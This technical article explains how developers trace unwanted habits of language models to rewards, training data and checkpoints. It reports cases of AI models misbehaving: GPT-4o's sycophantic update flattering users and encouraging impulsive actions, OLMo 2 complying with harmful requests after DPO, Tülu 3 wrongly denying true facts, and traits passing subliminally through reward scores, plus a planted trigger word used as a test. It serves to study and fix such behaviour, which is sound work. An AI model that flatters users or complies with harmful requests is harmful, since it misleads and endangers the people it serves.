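The prompt adds 0.2 with the previous model and 4.9 with the new one. The difference of 4.7 comes from combining the prompt with the new model, so it can't be divided into a percentage due to the prompt and a percentage due to training. Either rewriting the prompt or returning to the previous model would remove most of the occurrences.

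The new model has a trained tendency that the prompt brings out. If the developer only rewrote the prompt, a user's own instructions or another product's prompt could still bring it out. To remove the tendency, the developer would have to find the part of training that makes the new model differ from the old one.

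## How is a training component identified once traffic has pointed to it?

Once a developer has ruled out its users and its product as causes of a habit, it has a slice of traffic where the habit is common but still has many training components to consider. OpenAI was lucky that its slice, the Nerdy personality, had its own reward signal. Usually a slice only narrows the list of components, and the developer has to search its training records: the rollouts and their scores, the SFT and preference data, and saved copies of the model.

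### Auditing a reward signal

In a reward audit, the developer takes responses to the same task, some with the behavior and some without, and compares the scores that a reward signal gives them. For task *t*, let *R̄*ₜ¹ be the average score of the responses with the behavior and *R̄*ₜ⁰ the average score of the others. Over *T* tasks, the average difference is

*D* = (1/*T*) Σₜ (*R̄*ₜ¹ − *R̄*ₜ⁰).

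If *D* is clearly positive for one signal and near zero for the rest, that signal may be the cause. OpenAI did this kind of audit when it compared rollouts with and without creature words.

Even within a task, the responses still differ from each other in length, tone and quality. Suppose a reward adds *w* points for the word "goblin" and *c* points for every word of length, and *L̄*¹ and *L̄*⁰ are the average lengths of responses with and without a goblin. Then

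*D* = *w* + *c*(*L̄*¹ − *L̄*⁰).

If *c* is 0.001 and the goblin responses are 200 words longer, *D* is 0.2 even if the word itself isn't rewarded. Tone and quality can have the same effect, for instance if the model uses goblin metaphors mainly in its liveliest explanations.

*D* is a better guide than *w* to whether the reward could have made the word more common, because reinforcement learning strengthens whole responses. But the developer needs *w* to decide what to change. If *w* is zero, a penalty for "goblin" would suppress the word, but the model would still learn to write too much.

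The size of the difference also matters. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from a standard result about training that maximizes a reward *r* with a penalty of strength *β* for moving away from the starting model *π*₀. The best possible model under that objective is

*π*\*(*y*|*x*) ∝ *π*₀(*y*|*x*) · *e*^(*r*(*x*,*y*)/*β*),

where *x* is the prompt and *y* the response. If two responses start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.2, then with *β* = 0.1 the better one ends up *e*² ≈ 7.4 times as likely. A fortyfold difference would need a gap of about 0.37. Developers usually stop before the model reaches this optimum, so the formula gives a rough ceiling on what a reward could have done. Without a penalty there is no such ceiling, and a tiny preference can eventually take over.

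### Changing one thing at a time

To estimate *w*, the developer can change only the behavior and score the response again. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, had GPT-4o rewrite responses to add or remove one attribute. GPT-4o also corrected typos, although they had told it to change nothing else, so comparing the original with the rewrite would also measure the effect of the corrections. They instead had GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite to reverse the change in the attribute, and compared the two rewritten versions. GPT-4o had corrected the typos in both, so the effect of the corrections canceled out.

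The researchers tested the double rewrite on movie reviews, adding typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter should not affect a reward model's score. In one case, a review with typos scored −7.6, a rewrite that began with a consonant scored −5.6, and a second rewrite that began with a vowel again also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with a single rewrite wrongly suggested that the reward model penalized vowels, as did a plain comparison of averages. Both errors grew as the researchers added more typos, while the double rewrite correctly showed an effect near zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

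The method assumes that the rewriting model makes the same unintended changes in both directions, and that the reward for those changes doesn't depend on the attribute. The first assumption could fail for goblins if GPT-4o added a whole sentence to fit one in but deleted only a word to take one out. Reber and colleagues point out that removing an attribute from responses that have it can change the score by a different amount than adding it to responses that don't. Removal is probably the more relevant test for a verbal tic, since the model uses the word where it more or less fits.

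Guessing what a reward favors by reading high-scoring responses is unreliable. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained language models to compare two responses and name traits that might explain the difference in score. They then added each trait to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. Only 38% to 48% of the proposed traits raised the score when added and lowered it when removed. For GPT-4o, which had no special training for the task, the figure was 35% to 38%.

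A suspicious result for one reward is also weak evidence until the developer has audited the others. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five strong reward models and found continuing problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, and a bias toward the styles of particular models. A developer that audited only its newest reward might well find that it favors sycophancy, and miss an older reward that favors it just as much.

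### Searching the training data

SFT examples have no scores to compare, so the developer searches them for the behavior. Sometimes this is enough to find the source. For example, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* mentions that Anthropic found certain datasets had caused Claude to hallucinate details from fictional scenarios about misaligned AI.

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool called TURF for tracing behaviors that a word search can't find. For every training example, a language model writes ten short descriptions of the prompt and ten of the response, and TURF groups similar prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters. Given a bad response, TURF picks out the descriptions most responsible for the fault and retrieves the 1,000 most similar response descriptions from the training data. It then counts how often each kind of prompt appears in the training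 examples those descriptions came from.

Murray and colleagues used it on Tülu 3, an open model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), has published the training data. Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code when a user asked a language question in formal words. Of the 1,000 matches, 831 involved prompts with highly formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses were in a single coding dataset. Tülu 3 had apparently learned to respond to formal words with code. Searching for bad answers would not have revealed this, because the answers in the coding dataset were fine.

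The number of examples is a poor guide to their influence. Tülu 3 sometimes claims that Ai2 made other companies' models, and TURF traced this to 220 prompts about Tülu 3's own identity among 940,000 (about 0.02% of the data). A large amount of relevant text can also have very little effect. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated internal features linked to harmful behavior. The search found recurring stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, whereas training on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content did.

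The effect of the examples also depends on what the model did before training on them. SFT moves a model's word frequencies toward those in its training data. If 30 of every 100,000 example responses mention a goblin, but 50 of every 100,000 of the model's own responses to the same prompts do, training on those examples should make the model mention goblins less often. A developer could therefore learn more by comparing the data with the model's pre-training-run responses to the same prompts than by counting mentions in the data alone.

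In preference data, the relevant cases are pairs where only one response has the behavior. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, counted such pairs in 2,500 examples from a dataset used to train popular open reward models. When only one response used jargon, people had chosen that response 54.4% of the time. Reward models trained on the dataset preferred the jargon much more often than people did, and they disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the test pairs for jargon. So a slight lean is not a good reason to clear preference data, and the developer should also audit the reward model trained on it.

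Bhalla and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, to automate the search of preference data. Their software tests which features are more common in preferred responses than in rejected ones. To check that a small share of the data can instill a habit, they planted traits such as "Goblin Weave" in Llama-3.1-8B. Rewriting the responses to 5% of the SFT prompts and adding pairs for 5% of the preference prompts was enough to produce each trait.

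### Tracking the habit through training

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved partway through training. The developer can give every checkpoint the same prompts under the same settings, plot how often the behavior occurs, and mark when each component entered training. A component that entered after the rate began to rise can't have started the rise. For example, DeepSeek added preference-based rewards late in DeepSeek-R1's final stage, so it could rule them out as the origin of any habit that was already growing earlier in that stage.

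Comparing even two checkpoints can narrow the search to one stage of training. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, compares the open model OLMo 2 7B before and after direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model directly on pairs of accepted and rejected responses. Before DPO, the model tended to refuse a harmful request that came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. Afterward it complied much more often. This pointed to the DPO stage, which still contained 378,000 pairs.

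A habit can also grow long before it is visible on a chart. If training steadily adds to a word's score, the word's rate grows exponentially while it is rare. A rate that starts at 1 per 100,000 and doubles every 100 steps reaches 32 per 100,000 after 500 steps and about 1,000 per 100,000 after 1,000 steps. On an ordinary chart, the line looks flat until around step 700, and the developer might blame a component added to training around then. On a logarithmic scale, the same data form a straight line from the first step.

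If the habit is rare, sampling noise can hide a change between checkpoints. The developer can get a smoother curve by cutting off recorded responses just before the word "goblin" and calculating the probability each checkpoint assigns to it as the next word. The curve shows when the model's tendency to use the word changed, but it doesn't give the overall rate, because the word appeared at every point tested.

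The curve should start with the earliest stage available, because habits often survive later training. Tülu 3's SFT data included a math dataset in which 23% of the prompts used LaTeX, a notation for formulas, and 65% of the responses used a Python math library. The finished model had no access to Python but sometimes made up the library's output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary math questions without changing their meaning, the model used the library 50% more often and got more answers wrong. The habit had survived reinforcement learning that rewarded correct math answers. A developer who looked only at that last stage would have found the habit already present when the stage began, and could not have traced its origin.

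Comparing checkpoints also can't separate the effects of components that enter training together. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions over training with and without the Nerdy prompt, but doesn't say when each reward or dataset entered.

### Estimating the influence of each example

Most methods of training-data attribution use gradients to estimate how far each example or rollout moved the model toward a behavior. Let *θ* be the model's weights and *ℓ*(*z*, *θ*) the loss on a training example *z*, which is high when the model finds the example improbable. The gradient ∇*ℓ*(*z*, *θ*) is the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest, so a training step moves the weights the other way:

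*θ*′ = *θ* − *η*∇*ℓ*(*z*, *θ*),

where the learning rate *η* sets the size of the step. Now take a response *q* that shows the behavior. The step on *z* changes its loss by approximately

*ℓ*(*q*, *θ*′) − *ℓ*(*q*, *θ*) ≈ −*η* ∇*ℓ*(*q*, *θ*) · ∇*ℓ*(*z*, *θ*).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, the loss falls, and the model becomes more likely to write *q*. A method called TracIn adds up these effects over saved checkpoints:

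TracIn(*z*, *q*) = Σₜ *η*ₜ ∇*ℓ*(*q*, *θ*ₜ) · ∇*ℓ*(*z*, *θ*ₜ).

Influence functions, an older method, also correct for how gradients change with the weights. TRAK compresses the gradients to reduce computation, and GAS divides each gradient by its size so that only its direction matters.

In reinforcement learning, the developer multiplies a rollout's gradient by its advantage, which measures how far its score is above or below the average for the same prompt. A rollout that mentions goblins but scores below average therefore trains the model to mention them less.

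### BehaviorTrace

Researchers have mostly tested these methods on fixed datasets. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tests them on reinforcement learning, using a planted behavior with a known cause and the open-source test suite BehaviorTrace. The behavior was answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", and ten SFT examples first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a weak association between the two. The model then went through 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. During the first 200, the software picked half of the rollouts at random and gave them a large bonus if they contained "QZXBT". A good attribution method should rank these boosted rollouts above the rest.

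The boosted rollouts helped cause the "QZXBT" answers. In a closely matched earlier setup, retraining without them lowered the rate of these answers by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect.

Nautiyal trained the model three times with different random seeds. For each run, each method listed as many rollouts as had actually been boosted. A random list would be about 9% correct, and the gradient methods' lists were 38% to 42% correct. But ranking rollouts only by the size of their gradients, which uses no information about the behavior, scored 4.2 to 4.5 times chance and matched or beat the best targeted method in two of the three runs.

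The reason is the training algorithm, GRPO, which compares several rollouts for the same prompt and learns from the differences in their scores. When all the scores are the same, the gradient is zero. The planted bonus made scores differ, so steps with boosted rollouts tended to have large gradients. The methods had found the steps where the model learned something, but among those steps, every method did about as well as random guessing. This was partly unavoidable, because the software stored one gradient per step and couldn't distinguish the rollouts within it.

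Nautiyal then calculated a separate gradient for each rollout, using new responses from a saved checkpoint because the training logs did not contain the original text. Nautiyal scored each method by how often it ranked a response with "QZXBT" above one without it, so guessing would score 50%. By that checkpoint, 82% to 93% of responses contained the word, and the model assigned low probability to responses without it. Fluency, the probability the model assigns to a response, could therefore identify the behavior by itself. In the third run, fluency scored 72.4%, compared with 72.1% for gradient size and 66.9% for gradient direction.

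With fluency adjusted for, the results depended on the run:

| Run | Gradient direction | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|
| First | 48.6% | 72.6% |
| Second | 62.4% | 52.4% |
| Third | 62.9% | 73.7% |

Someone who had trained only the second model would have concluded that direction identifies the responsible rollouts and size doesn't, the opposite of what they would have concluded from the first model alone. When Nautiyal drew new responses from the second model, the 62.4% fell to 52.6%, so even repeating the measurement on one model could change the conclusion. The habit itself also varied between the three finished models, which answered the trigger with "QZXBT" 100%, 40% and 70% of the time despite identical settings.

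One signal was consistent across all three runs. Nautiyal took the gradient of the word's own tokens, instead of the whole response, and compared it with a target built from places where the model had used the word naturally. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30. When the target was an artificial reply that began with "QZXBT", the similarities were −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11. In a long response, the gradients of the other words seem to outweigh those of the word's few tokens.

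These results come from one small model and one nonsense word, and a larger model or another algorithm might behave differently. The planted word also made the task easier than most real ones, since a simple text search would have found nearly all the responsible rollouts. Attribution would be most useful for behaviors like sycophancy, which have no telltale word, and Nautiyal says it is unknown whether the token-level signal would persist for them.

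### Using the model's internal activations

Other methods compare activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Goodfire used 150 harmful requests that included formatting instructions, all of which OLMo 2 refused before DPO and answered afterward. For each request, the researchers fed both responses to the earlier checkpoint, averaged its activations over each response and subtracted one average from the other. The mean of these differences gave a direction for the behavior. They then computed the same difference between the accepted and rejected responses in every DPO pair, and ranked the pairs by how closely each difference matched the behavior's direction.

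The highest-ranked pairs had harmful prompts, often with detailed instructions on tone and format, and the accepted response complied while the rejected one refused. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing once the direction was ready, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a language model that judged each pair. Retraining without the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs reduced the harmful behavior by 63%, a larger reduction than with either of the other two rankings.

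Twenty models had written the responses in the DPO data, and Goodfire got a larger reduction, 84%, by removing the data from the four worst models. This result is more useful for finding a training component, because scores for individual examples can be noisy, but adding them up by source can still reveal which datasets to investigate.

*Concept Influence (2026)* measures influence on an internal direction that represents a concept, instead of on one output, and shows that simple activation methods approximate this calculation and run more than ten times faster. *Where Did It Go Wrong? (2025)* uses gradients with respect to the activations instead of the weights to reduce noise and computation.

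Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimate how a training example changes the *reasons* for a behavior. They studied when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refuses a request. First they chose 75 internal features and fitted a linear formula that predicts refusal from them:

*W* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + *λI*)⁻¹ *X*ᵀ*Y*.

Here *X* holds the features' activations on a set of prompts, *Y* holds the log-probability that the model begins with "I can't", and *λ* keeps the weights *W* from growing too large. The researchers then took one training step on an SFT example and estimated the resulting change Δ*W*. The example can change *W* by altering how the model represents the prompts or how readily it refuses them, and the method separates these two effects.

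Habibi and colleagues did this for 200 examples and found that many had side effects on features unrelated to their purpose. Retraining without the examples that mainly affected such features improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over training on all of them. However, the formula only roughly approximates the model. It predicted refusals correctly for 63.9% to 69.6% of test prompts, and on the mixture of harmful and harmless prompts it was only 1.6 points more accurate than always guessing the more common answer. The influence scores also depended heavily on gradient size, and correcting for size reversed the expected order of harmful and harmless examples. Given BehaviorTrace, an obvious check would be to compare against a ranking by gradient size alone.

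All these methods work best when a small part of the data is responsible, which may not be true for many habits. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes trying to remove ordinary assistant habits from a version of OLMo, using gradients, activations and language-model judges to choose which SFT examples to drop. For most habits, none of the methods beat dropping examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", but removing the 10% that the methods selected did not make "Your feelings are valid" any less common in the model's responses. The methods did work when the researchers mixed a known set of harmful examples into harmless ones.

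Training only on coding problems also brought out most of the habits. The model may have picked them up before SFT, and almost any assistant-like data may be enough to bring them out. If so, a list of the most influential examples would be misleading, because none of them would be necessary.

### What traffic adds

Deployment traffic can give each of these methods a better starting point, first by helping the developer define the behavior precisely. In the goblin case, the habit is using a goblin as a metaphor in an answer about something else. If the developer counted every mention of goblins, a reward audit would partly measure how much fantasy raises the reward, and a data search would return thousands of stories unrelated to the habit.

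Traffic also supplies realistic prompts. OLMo 2's harmful compliance nearly disappeared when Goodfire removed the formatting instructions, so a developer who tested the checkpoints with plain harmful requests would have seen little difference between them. BehaviorTrace found a signal with natural uses of the word but not with an artificial one. If privacy rules bar the use of real conversations, the developer can write prompts that match the topics, tone and settings of the slice of traffic where the habit is common.

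Finally, the slices help the developer choose which components to audit first. Auditing a short list of candidates produces fewer false leads than auditing every reward signal, and it makes slower methods practical, such as rewriting thousands of responses twice. But the list can leave out the real cause. Tülu 3's habit came from a coding dataset, which would be an unlikely candidate when a model mishandles language questions. If none of the candidates favors the behavior, the developer should search the rest of the training data before attributing the behavior to the closest match.

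## What does a controlled ablation add, and what does it cost?

A controlled ablation can measure a component's effect on a behavior, which a reward audit can't. The effect is *r*₁ − *r*₀, the difference between the behavior's average rates in models trained with the component (*r*₁) and without it (*r*₀), all else equal.

### Why one retrained model isn't enough

The rates have to be averages because two training runs with identical settings but different random seeds produce different models. The seed determines the order of the examples, the starting values of any new weights and, in reinforcement learning, which responses the model samples.

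In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek, but the training didn't improve accuracy. They blamed the data and built five more datasets, none of which helped. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and the models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same test. That spread was wider than any of the differences between datasets that they had been trying to explain.

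If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation *σ*, a developer who wants a 90% chance of detecting an effect of size Δ at the usual 5% level needs about

*n* = 2[(1.96 + 1.28)*σ* / Δ]²

runs of each version. With *σ* at 4.4 points, that is about 11 runs per version for an effect of 6.3 points and 40 for an effect of 3.2. Kirouane and Petrocheilos couldn't afford either.

Some behaviors vary much less between runs. All three of their models reasoned almost entirely in Greek, so a few runs would have been enough to study that behavior. The nonsense word in BehaviorTrace varied far more, with rates of 100%, 40% and 70% in the three models. The standard deviation is 30 points, so by the same formula, detecting a 30-point effect would take about 21 runs per version.

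Using the same seeds for both versions can reduce the number of runs needed. If the paired results have a correlation of *ρ*, the developer needs only 1 − *ρ* times as many runs. The reduction may be small in reinforcement learning, where each model trains on its own responses, so the two runs soon diverge.

### The experiment missing from the goblin case

OpenAI removed the Nerdy reward and filtered creature words out of the training data at the same time. Separating the effects of these two changes would take four versions of the model, one for each combination of the reward on or off and the creature-filled SFT examples kept or filtered.

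All four versions should start from the same pretrained model. To keep the SFT datasets the same size, the developer could replace each filtered example with a creature-free answer to the same prompt. The versions without the Nerdy reward should still train under the Nerdy prompt and receive the other rewards. Otherwise, they would differ from the versions with the Nerdy reward in more than that reward.

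The most informative measurement is the rate of goblin metaphors *without* the Nerdy prompt, where OpenAI never applied the reward. These invented results, per 100,000 responses, show what three explanations would predict:

| Nerdy reward | Creature examples | Transfer from the reward | SFT examples | Another shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Kept | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| On | Filtered | 32 | 5 | 38 |
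| Off | Kept | 12 | 39 | 39 |
| Off | Filtered | 4 | 4 | 37 |

If the habit transferred from Nerdy training, turning off the reward should make mentions of goblins rarer even in ordinary conversations. If neither change has much effect, something else made the word more common under every prompt, such as a different reward that favors lively metaphors. OpenAI's training curves fit either explanation.

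A strong effect in the SFT column wouldn't rule out the Nerdy reward as a cause, because an earlier model trained on that reward may have written the SFT examples. To test OpenAI's proposed feedback loop, the developer would need to train two generations of models. It would train an older model with and without the reward, have each version write SFT examples, and train a new model on each set.

The reward and the examples could also depend on each other. Call the four rates *r*₁₁, *r*₁₀, *r*₀₁ and *r*₀₀, with the reward first and the examples second. Their interaction is

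*I* = (*r*₁₁ − *r*₀₁) − (*r*₁₀ − *r*₀₀).

In the transfer column, the reward adds 28 with or without the examples, so *I* is zero. If the rates were instead 40, 6, 12 and 4, the reward would add 28 with the examples but only 2 without them. Removing either the reward or the examples alone would then eliminate most of the goblins.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's sycophancy problem in April 2025 shows how such interactions can go undetected in a company's tests. For its regular updates to GPT-4o, OpenAI tested many small training changes independently, then evaluated the combined model before launch. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

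The combined model did well in prepared tests and in A/B tests with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model based on the favorable test results despite these impressions. It later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

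Random assignment made the groups of users in the A/B tests similar, but it couldn't ensure that the tests measured the right outcome. OpenAI judged the results by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the update had trained the model on thumbs ratings. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model should do better in such a test. The tests may have measured users' approval accurately while nobody measured sycophancy.

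In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account, on May 2, was more cautious. Its "early assessment" was that the individual changes "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". OpenAI had seen memory worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

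The caution is appropriate, because OpenAI reports no training run that left out one of the changes. The rollback removed all of them together. If the sycophancy then went away, that is good evidence that the update as a whole caused it, but it doesn't show whether the thumbs reward or some other part was responsible. The system prompt also changed a day earlier, which makes traffic before and after the rollback harder to compare.

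### Changes that do harm only in combination

A simple model shows how changes can pass every individual test and still fail together. Suppose a model gives whichever answer its training scores higher, and its primary reward gives a candid answer 5 points more than a flattering one. Three changes each favor flattery by 2 points:

| Changes included | Candid answer's lead | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
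| None | 5 | Candid |
| Any one | 3 | Candid |
| Any two | 1 | Candid |
| All three | −1 | Flattering |

A developer who tested each change alone would approve all three. A developer who removed each one separately from the finished update would find that every removal fixed the problem, and could blame any of the three for the whole effect. Real training is less abrupt, but OpenAI has suggested a similar cause, that several changes weakened a reward that had been holding sycophancy in check.

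A developer with *n* components needs up to 2^*n* versions to rule out every such combination. That is 8 versions for three components and 1,024 for ten, not counting repeat runs with new seeds. Testing ten components only singly and in pairs takes 56 versions, including the version with no components.

Statisticians have long used fractional factorial designs to test a balanced selection of the combinations. By training 32 versions, a developer could estimate the individual effects of ten components without interference from interactions between pairs. This assumes that interactions among three or more components are small, which is not true in the table.

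The order of training can matter too. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three base models on survey answers that favored one demographic group or another in controlled proportions. On questions covered by the training data, models that answered directly usually became more one-sided than their data. The effect was weakest when DPO came before GRPO and considerably stronger when the order was reversed. A complete description of a pipeline therefore includes the order of its components as well as which ones are on or off.

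### Removing part of a reward

Turning off one reward can change the influence of the others, even if the developer doesn't adjust them. GRPO takes the difference between each response's reward and its group's mean, then divides it by the group's standard deviation. If the total reward is the sum of two independent signals with equal spread, removing one reduces the standard deviation by a factor of √2, so the remaining signal counts about 41% more.

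A developer can reduce this problem by removing only the suspicious part of a reward. Kim and Choi (2026) did this in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, which tests whether a judge's preference for an animal can pass to another model through scores alone. The student models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or numbers under rules that barred the animals' names. In the main experiments, the judge was the student's own base model, either given a system prompt that said it loved one animal or fine-tuned to prefer it. The judge scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text, and the student trained on those scores for 80 steps of GRPO.

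Each student was paired with another that had the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that preferred a different animal. Kim and Choi measured how far the two students' preferences moved apart. Without this pairing, ordinary changes such as learning the list format would have hidden the effect, since they varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much.

The researchers tried 48 combinations of student, judge type, list type and animal pair. Two failed a check on the validity of the lists. The other 46 had 8 to 28 pairs of twins each. In 17 of those 46 combinations, the student's preference moved toward its judge's animal, at a false-discovery rate of 5%.

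For the ablation, both judges scored every list. Kim and Choi split the student's reward into a shared part *c*, the average of the two scores, and a trait part *s*, half the difference between them. They then trained on

*r* = *c* + *αs*.

With *α* = 1 this is the original reward, and with *α* = 0 it no longer includes the animal preference. When *α* = 0 was tested in two combinations with eight pairs each, the transfer disappeared in both (*p* = 0.023 and 0.031). The students changed as much overall as before, and their lists were just as valid.

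The design almost guarantees that the transfer disappears. With *s* removed, both twins receive the same reward, so nothing pushes them toward different animals on average. The more useful findings are that the rest of the training carried on normally and that the transfer came from a part of the reward with only a few percent of its variance. An investigator who looked only at the judges' average scores could easily miss that part.

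The effects were also small. In the successful combinations, the relative likelihood of the two animal names differed between twins by about 7% on average, and the animals that students named in sampled answers rarely changed. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family or was an 8-billion-parameter model. But the method also worked for less benign traits. When a judge liked harsh answers, the Qwen student described itself as harsher than its twin did, although it had written only meaningless lists.

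OpenAI could split the Nerdy reward in a similar way. For each response *y*, a model would write a copy *y*′ with the creature metaphor replaced by an equally playful one, and the reward would be

*R*(*y*′) + *α*[*R*(*y*) − *R*(*y*′)].

At *α* = 1, this is the ordinary Nerdy reward. At *α* = 0, it still rewards playfulness but gives no bonus for mentioning the creature. If goblins became just as common at *α* = 0, then rewarding the playful style was enough to increase use of the word. The comparison would answer the question OpenAI's audit left open, provided the rewriting model didn't change anything else that affects the score.

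### Removing training data

For SFT data, the cleanest ablations remove a habit from the examples and change nothing else. Tülu 3 tends to end its answers to two-part math problems with "I hope it is correct". Murray and colleagues found the pattern in more than 100,000 SFT examples, and the phrase appeared in 93% of examples with the two-part format. They trained a grid of models on different numbers of these examples, some with the phrase and some with it deleted. Models that never saw the phrase in SFT never used it, so pretraining alone was not enough to cause the habit. In the other models, the phrase's frequency depended on the mixture.

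Murray and colleagues used the same approach for a more harmful behavior. When a user asks when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 may reply that he didn't. They suspected the cause was about 250 examples in CoCoNot, a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that trains the model to push back. In these examples, the model correctly rejects a false invention, such as James Watt's airplane. Removing them reduced the false denials, and so did adding examples that accept true inventions. All the retrained models kept the intended skill, still rejecting more than 90% of false inventions.

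Leaving out the rest of CoCoNot lowered the background rate of denials further. Murray and colleagues interpret this as a sign that datasets interact, but it could also mean that each dataset adds its own share of denials. To show an interaction, they would need to find that the 250 examples have a different effect with the rest of CoCoNot than without it.

Deleting an example is only one way to ablate it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes an experiment on OLMo 2 1B that changes the same 1,600 of 64,000 SFT examples in four ways: deleting them, doubling their weight, replacing their responses with refusals, and replacing their responses with compliant answers. If deletion barely changed how often the model refuses but rewriting changed it a lot, the chosen prompts would be an effective place to teach refusal, even though their original responses had taught little of it. A developer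 looking for the cause of an existing behavior should rely more on the deletion result.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran a crossed experiment much like the one missing from the goblin case. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each other's instruction data as well as their own, with three seeds for every combination. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number in the question. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data, and seeds mattered less.

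The result is a reason to question the assumption that a strange habit must come from recent training. The experiment shows that something about the starting model matters more than the instruction data. However, OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as in pretraining data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the pretraining text.

### What released checkpoints can show

Outsiders can get part of the benefit of an ablation without training anything if a developer has released the checkpoint from each training stage. The checkpoint after SFT is a version of the final model without preference training or reinforcement learning.

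*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to pick any word, and 46% of the answers were "serendipity". To find out where in training such convergence begins, Parikh asked each released stage of OLMo 3.1 32B the same question about 200 times. The base model never said "serendipity". The word was the most common answer after SFT, at 14%, then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning.

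The word "serendipity" appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples. In the examples that teach tool use, an artificial random-word tool returns it more often than any other word. So far, this explanation rests only on a correlation. Replacing "serendipity" in those examples and repeating SFT would test it.

Comparisons with a base model are harder because a base model often doesn't answer the question, so Parikh also looked at the probabilities that the models gave to popular answers in 96 categories, such as "oak" for a tree. The base models already ranked the usual favorite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In OLMo 3.1 32B, SFT left that percentage unchanged but made the favorite more probable. Much of what looks like a new preference after SFT may already have been in the base model.

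*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared how a base model and its instruction-tuned version continued medical abstracts. The tuned version used "radar" 2,590% more often than the base model because several of the abstracts were about radar and the tuned version stayed on topic.

Sometimes every training stage seems to add to a habit. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) counted the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y", which five commercial models used 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as human writers. In five open model families, the construction was more common after SFT than in the base model, and in the two families with a DPO checkpoint, it was more common still after DPO. Preferred answers in the DPO data also contained it more often than rejected ones, by 14.7% in Tülu 3 and 26.5% in OLMo 2.

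These figures all suggest that preference data contributes, but DPO changes many things at once. Peng and colleagues propose the missing experiment, in which a developer edits only the preference pairs containing the construction, keeps the starting model and the amount of training fixed, and repeats the run with several seeds.

*The Last Fingerprint* (2026) concludes that post-training can either suppress or amplify the same tendency, so its effect on a habit may differ from one company's models to another's. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used 4 em dashes in 8,186 words and the instruction-tuned version used none in 9,241, while OpenAI's models used about 14 per 1,000 words. The Llama sample is tiny, though, and OpenAI's models have their own pretraining, so the large contrast between companies may not come from post-training alone.

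### Where ablations fall short

The most obvious limit on a controlled ablation is the compute it takes, although a developer rarely has to repeat all of training. If it has saved checkpoints, it can restart from just before the component was introduced. For DeepSeek-R1's preference-based rewards, it would repeat only the last 400 steps of the final stage. Ablating an earlier component takes more compute because the developer also has to repeat every later stage. In the goblin experiment, one complete set of four versions would need two rounds of SFT and four of reinforcement learning. With five seeds, it would need 10 rounds of SFT and 20 of reinforcement learning.

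Even small projects leave ablations unfinished. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes experiments on the reward for a tool-using model. The team finished four tests of the reward's overall structure, but only some of the runs that removed one signal at a time. When it removed all the auxiliary signals together, the model collapsed into endless tool calls, and the team stopped the run around step 600. Such an ablation shows that the auxiliary signals are needed, but it would be useless for measuring a verbal habit because the resulting model no longer behaves normally.

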